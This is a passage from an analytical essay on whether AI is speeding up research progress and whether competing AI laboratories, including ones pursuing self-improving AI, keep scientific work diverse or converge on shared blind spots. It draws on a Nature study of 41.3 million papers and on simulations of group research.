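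Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown since the company prepared its report. More frequent releases also do not necessarily mean faster growth in ability, since a company can release several versions of similar technology. Or AI's help may be making up for the growing difficulty of the research, as larger budgets did for chipmakers, in which case AI would be a major cause of progress even though the pace stayed the same. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are less precise than the report, and he has a commercial reason to describe the company's progress favorably.

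The evidence from 2026 so far contradicts the claim that AI improvement has stalled, but it does not establish that an explosion has begun. In an explosion, each comparable gain would take less and less time, without a matching rise in spending. TasteVal shows this trend in one part of research, but Google's report did not find it in research as a whole.

### Whether rival laboratories supply variety

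AI can also narrow a field without making individual researchers less productive. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Nature*, January 2026) analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent with AI use, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

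One likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so its users gather in the same areas. As in March's simulation, a choice that benefits each member can leave the group with less variety. The decline in topics is fairly small, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ambition or funding. Much of the study's data also predates today's AI agents, which can gather new data or propose topics themselves. The study therefore shows more about how people have used AI than about what AI would choose to investigate.

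If each AI laboratory narrows in a similar way, progress may depend on whether the laboratories differ. Newer laboratories are trying to improve AI in other ways. Axios reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. Former Google researchers founded Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first to improve the design of its own models.

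More companies do not guarantee more variety. Google is supplying Discovery Loop with money and computing power, and Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, another young company, to lead work on self-improvement at OpenAI. Such ties spread useful ideas, but they can also lead everyone to pursue the same ones. Reed argues that the industry has already converged on programming and AI research as its main targets. If all the laboratories use similar models, chips and tests, they may share blind spots.

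Fang and colleagues' simulations suggest that groups do best when they exchange some ideas but work mostly apart. Competition can help keep laboratories apart, because each has reason to hide its best methods. It can also lead them to copy each other. A laboratory that falls behind on a popular benchmark may lose customers and investors, and copying a rival's success is usually safer than spending a year on a design that may fail.

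To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could track how much laboratories differ in model design, training methods and research topics, and whether their models fail on the same problems. Laboratories keep much of this information secret, but outsiders can compare the failures of publicly available models. If models from different companies increasingly made the same mistakes, rivalry would offer less protection against a shared dead end.
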